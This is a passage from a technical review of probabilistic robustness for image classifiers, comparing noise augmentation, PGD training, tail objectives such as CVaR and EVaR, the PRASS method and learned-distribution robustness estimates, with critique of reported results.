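In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise and tested each network on all three. Laplace noise resembles Gaussian noise but produces extreme values more often. All the networks were trained to minimise the mean loss, so the comparison does not cover tail objectives. The table gives accuracy at a noise radius of 0.12, about four times the training radius, and counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

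| Training | Clean accuracy | Uniform test noise | Gaussian test noise | Laplace test noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 47.07 | 30.60 | 29.79 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 70.48 | 49.32 | 48.09 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32 | 85.32 | 70.46 | 69.42 |
| Laplace noise | 93.61 | 84.40 | 66.42 | 65.16 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 94.85 | 91.54 | 91.29 |

Under Gaussian noise, the network trained on uniform noise gets 49% of these images right, the one trained on Gaussian noise 70%, and the PGD-trained one 92%. The mismatch between training and test noise doesn't explain the first network's low accuracy, because that network also trails the other noise-trained networks by about 14 points or more under uniform noise, the kind it was trained on.

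The size of the noise is a better explanation. Gaussian noise with a nominal radius of 0.08 and uniform noise with a radius of 0.10 give almost the same scores: 61.9% and 61.7% for the ordinary network, 82.5% and 82.3% for the network trained on uniform noise, and 96.7% and 96.6% for the PGD-trained network. Gaussian noise therefore seems about 25% stronger than uniform noise at the same nominal radius, so training on it means training on larger perturbations.

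The shape of the noise should also matter little. A linear score adds up 3,072 independent pixel shifts, and their sum is close to normal whatever the distribution of each shift, as long as a few pixels don't dominate. Only the standard deviation of the noise then affects the result much. At the training radius, the network trained on uniform noise loses just 0.4 points when the test noise changes from uniform to Gaussian.

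Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that each network gets right under Gaussian noise:

| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.0 |
| Uniform noise | 92.9 | 77.7 | 63.5 | 46.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.6 | 86.1 | 77.8 | 65.8 |
| PGD | 83.4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 76.7 |

By this count, Gaussian noise training does better than PGD training until the noise reaches roughly three times the training radius. Someone who expects noise that large could also train on it, which worked better than PGD training in Wang, Webb and Rainforth's experiments.

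PRBench also tested its CVaR network on larger noise, but only uniform noise. At a radius of 0.12, the network still gets 68.3% of the images it classifies correctly without noise right, slightly less than the 70.5% for ordinary noise augmentation. Training on the tail at a smaller radius therefore gave no extra protection at this one.

The advantage of PGD training also depends on the network. ViT-Large, a transformer that was already pre-trained when Zhang and colleagues used it, has a clean accuracy of 98.0% after noise augmentation and 87.9% after PGD training. Under uniform noise at 0.12, its accuracy on all images is about 89% after noise augmentation and about 86% after PGD training. Even ordinary training gives an accuracy about one percentage point higher than PGD training does under this noise.

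### How much change the tail objectives already allow for

In theory, a tail objective offers some protection against a wrong r. With ρ = 0.01, the mean loss under the real noise can't exceed the CVaR under r if no perturbation is more than 100 times as likely under the real noise as under r.

In 3,072 dimensions, very few realistic changes in the noise meet this condition. If r is uniform over a box, a larger box contains perturbations that r never produces, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Multiplying each side of the box by s < 1 multiplies the density by s⁻³⁰⁷², which passes 100 once the sides are 0.15% shorter. EVaR's limit on the divergence from r is a little looser. With Gaussian noise and the same ρ, it covers an increase in standard deviation of about 3.9%.

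A network may still cope with changes outside these limits, but a 1% tolerance can fail quickly, as a linear classifier shows. If the classifier mislabels an image on exactly 1% of perturbations, the image is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the decision boundary. If the noise becomes four times as large, the distance is only 0.58 standard deviations and the classifier mislabels the image 28% of the time. But if a linear classifier with equal weights just withstands an attacker whose shift is 96 standard deviations, the boundary is still 24 standard deviations away after the noise quadruples. This would explain why PGD-trained networks hold up so well on noise they weren't trained on.

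### An opponent who picks the distribution

When the distribution of perturbations is unknown, distributionally robust training minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, and its behaviour depends on that set. If the set contains every distribution on the box, the worst one puts all its probability on the single worst perturbation, and the method reduces to adversarial training.

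CVaR and EVaR limit how much the opponent can reweight r. A Wasserstein limit instead restricts how far the opponent can move probability, including to places where r has none. If the opponent starts from the clean images and the root-mean-square distance moved may be at most κ, then under mild conditions the worst average loss is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\kappa^2+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_\delta\big(\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

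The inner problem is an attack with a penalty on distance. The adversary can move images that are hard to flip only a little and move vulnerable ones further. PAT's search, as implemented, has the same form with λ = 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71, though it is derived differently.

The entropy-regularised version replaces the search with an exponentially weighted average:

$$\frac1t\ln\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\Big[e^{\,t\left(\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2\right)}\Big]$$

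This formula is a tilted loss with a penalty on distance. If r is Gaussian, the penalty only narrows the distribution, so the formula equals an ordinary tilted loss under weaker noise, minus a constant. We can estimate it from random samples, as in the work of Piat and colleagues, but these miss rare failures, as they do for the other tail objectives.

A Wasserstein limit can allow for larger noise, but it then also allows large adversarial changes, because it restricts only the distance moved, whether the movement is random or deliberate. Turning uniform noise of radius 8/255 into uniform noise of radius 0.12 moves it by a root-mean-square distance of 2.84. An adversary allowed that distance could choose a change of length 2.84 to try to make the network fail, while the longest change in the 8/255 box has length 1.74. Training against all such changes would bring back the loss of clean accuracy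 that tail methods try to avoid.

### PRASS: searching for a harmful distribution

In *PRASS*, Zhang and colleagues let the opponent adjust a Gaussian perturbation distribution and train the network on the EVaR of the loss under the result. One update goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with a Gaussian whose parameters are η.
2. Draw M perturbations from it and compute the loss ℓ at each.
3. Give each draw a weight S(exp(ζℓ)), where ζ acts like t in the tilted loss and S is a bounded function that never decreases.
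4. Move η in the direction that makes the heavily weighted draws more likely.
5. After K such moves, estimate EVaR under the new Gaussian and change the network's weights to lower it.

For the Gaussian's centre, the direction in step 4 is the weighted average of the draws minus the current centre. For example, suppose a single pixel has its centre at 0 and four invented draws of −3, −1, 2 and 4, with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.6. With ζ = 1 and S leaving the exponentials unchanged, the weighted average is 1.9, so the centre moves up, towards the draws with the highest losses.

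This method, known as adaptive stochastic search, needs only the losses and no gradient with respect to the pixels, but it estimates the direction only roughly. Suppose the loss is linear and varies by one unit under noise with standard deviation σ per pixel. With ζ = 1, the ideal move has length σ, while the random error from 100 draws has length at least 5.5σ. Repeated moves can average out some of this error because their useful parts add up faster than their random parts.

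*PRASS* requires the distribution to stay inside the box but sets no minimum width. If the Gaussian can become arbitrarily narrow, the worst EVaR approaches the loss at the worst point, and solving the objective exactly amounts to adversarial training. Any intermediate behaviour then comes from restrictions on the Gaussian or from stopping the search early.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRASS on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the usual box sizes. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a ResNet-18, with 200 random perturbations per image. An image that the network misclassifies when clean counts as a failure in ProbAcc. The last column gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

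| Training | Clean | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.58 | 85.73 | 82.34 | 0.03 |
| PGD | 80.32 | 79.24 | 78.97 | 44.49 |
| PRL, ρ = 0.1 | 90.00 | 84.12 | 82.07 | 0.02 |
| PRASS, ρ = 0.01 | 91.99 | 89.95 | 89.07 | 5.09 |
| PRASS, ρ = 0.1 | 92.21 | 90.51 | 88.52 | 4.27 |

At a tolerance of 5%, PRASS scores seven points higher than PRL, and its clean accuracy is also higher. On CIFAR-100, its best ProbAcc(0.05) is 63.4%, compared with 59.8% for PRL and 45.3% for ordinary training. On MNIST, every method scores above 96% and PRASS leads by less than half a point.

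PRASS's lead over PRL is hard to trust, because PRL does much worse here than in its inventors' tests. Robey and colleagues reported a ProbAcc(0.05) of 90.6% for PRL on CIFAR-10, with the same kind of network and the same box. This is 8.6 points above the figure for PRL in *PRASS*, and above the figure for PRASS too. Different test noise may explain the gap, but poorly tuned baselines seem at least as likely an explanation.

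There are also errors in the tables. On MNIST, PRASS with ρ = 0.01 has a ProbAcc of 98.2% at a tolerance of 10% and 99.0% at 5%, even though any image that passes at 5% must also pass at 10%. For CIFAR-100, two tables list the same figures, one under a tolerance of 1% and the other under 10%. Zhang and colleagues also certify images with a statistical test. It should normally pass fewer images than plain sampling, but on CIFAR-10 at a tolerance of 20%, it passes 91.3% of images for PRASS with ρ = 0.01, while sampling passes 91.0%.

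They conclude that adversarial training does not help with probabilistic robustness, while PRBench concludes the opposite. The studies conflict mostly because they count different images. At a tolerance of 5%, dividing ProbAcc by clean accuracy gives about 98% for PGD training, 97% for PRASS and 90% for ordinary training.

The PRASS paper also claims that PRASS generalizes better from training images to test images. Its bound on the gap grows only logarithmically with the network's width, but it also contains the factor exp(cζ), where c is the largest possible loss. With c = 2.3, ζ = 5 and 50,000 training images, one term of the 95% bound is about 1,600, even though the loss can't exceed 2.3.

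Zhang and colleagues present the search as a way to handle an uncertain distribution, but they don't compare the networks across different kinds or sizes of noise, which is the most important test. They also don't report results for EVaR training without the search or for noise augmentation, so we can't tell how much the search contributes.

### Measuring robustness without a fixed distribution

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness puts the search into the measurement. For one image, it is the lowest probability of a correct answer under any distribution in a permitted set 𝒫:

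$$\inf_{r\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the average of this quantity lies between worst-case accuracy and accuracy under any fixed r in the set. This average equals worst-case accuracy if the set includes distributions concentrated on a single point. As with distributionally robust training, the result depends on which distributions the set excludes.

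The estimator uses a mixture of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussians. The method freezes the classifier and trains a small second network to set the mixture's weights, centres and covariances from the image's features, its label, both or neither. Each sample from the mixture is a short list of numbers, which the program smoothly enlarges to the size of the image and squeezes into the box of permitted perturbations. Training lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest other score. The program then draws new perturbations for the test images that the classifier labels correctly without perturbation, and counts how many predictions remain correct.

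At a radius of 16/255, twice the usual size, an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scores 76.3% under a learned distribution with seven Gaussians. The same network scores 97.2% under uniform noise, 95.3% under Gaussian noise and zero under AutoAttack. At 8/255, it scores 91.0% under the learned distribution and 99.3% under uniform noise. Fixed noise therefore gives higher estimates of robustness than a learned distribution.

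Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. It is lower than the fixed-noise figures, but it is not a lower bound on robustness, because the search may fail to find the worst distribution. As they acknowledge in an appendix, restricting the search to a limited family of mixtures can only raise the minimum. Their own results show how large the error can be:

- A distribution that depends on the image can do at least as much harm as one that doesn't. Yet the estimates are 84.2% with image dependence and 73.3% without it, so the first search missed the minimum by at least 11 points.
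- Letting the distribution depend only on the label gives 64.9%. Without the enlargement step, the label-dependent estimate falls to 36.9%, though Wang and colleagues left this version out of the main experiments because its training was unstable and expensive.
- For a ResNet-50, the estimate is 86.8% when the search uses that network's own features and 80.1% when it uses a ResNet-18's.

The estimate is therefore best read like accuracy under an attack, as an upper bound that a better search could lower.

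Even so, it changes the comparison between ordinary and adversarial training. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 scores 95.6% at 16/255, but its clean accuracy is 72.4%, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary network. Counting all test images, the ordinary network leads by about 85% to 72% under uniform noise, but the PGD-trained one leads by 69% to 67% under the learned distributions. The same reversal occurs for a wide residual network, but not for ResNet-50. These scores may overstate the PGD-trained networks' robustness, because the search used features from ordinary networks.

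Wang and colleagues use the method only to evaluate frozen classifiers. Training a classifier against it would mean refitting the perturbation distribution as the classifier changes. One full fit for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes 50 passes through the data at about 69 seconds each, or nearly an hour on their hardware. PRASS makes training practical by adjusting a single Gaussian during training, but that Gaussian is much less flexible than the distribution Wang and colleagues fit.

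### Blur, rotation and reworded prompts

A network that stays accurate under pixel noise may still lose much of its accuracy under natural changes. Wang and colleagues also tested their networks on the mildest level of several common corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-18 keeps 97% of its clean accuracy under uniform noise and 74% under motion blur. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures are 95% and 34%. Their learned distributions give lower scores than fixed noise does, but don't rank the networks reliably either. Of the four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, VGG16 has the lowest score but the second-best accuracy under motion blur.

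Tail training might work better on some natural changes than on pixel noise. In a rotation, only the angle is random. If r is uniform from −30° to 30° and ρ is 0.1, CVaR covers every distribution on that range whose density is never more than ten times that of r. This includes angles drawn uniformly from any 6° stretch, so a user could be quite wrong about which angles are common and the guarantee would still hold. Twenty draws also sample the range fairly well, with an average gap of about 3°. Weather is harder to describe with so few numbers. For prompts to a language model, r would depend on who or what rewords them, and the distance between two wordings has no obvious definition.

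PRL, PRASS and PRBench's CVaR networks all train on pixel noise, so their results are not solid evidence of how well tail training works for rotation, blur, weather or reworded prompts.
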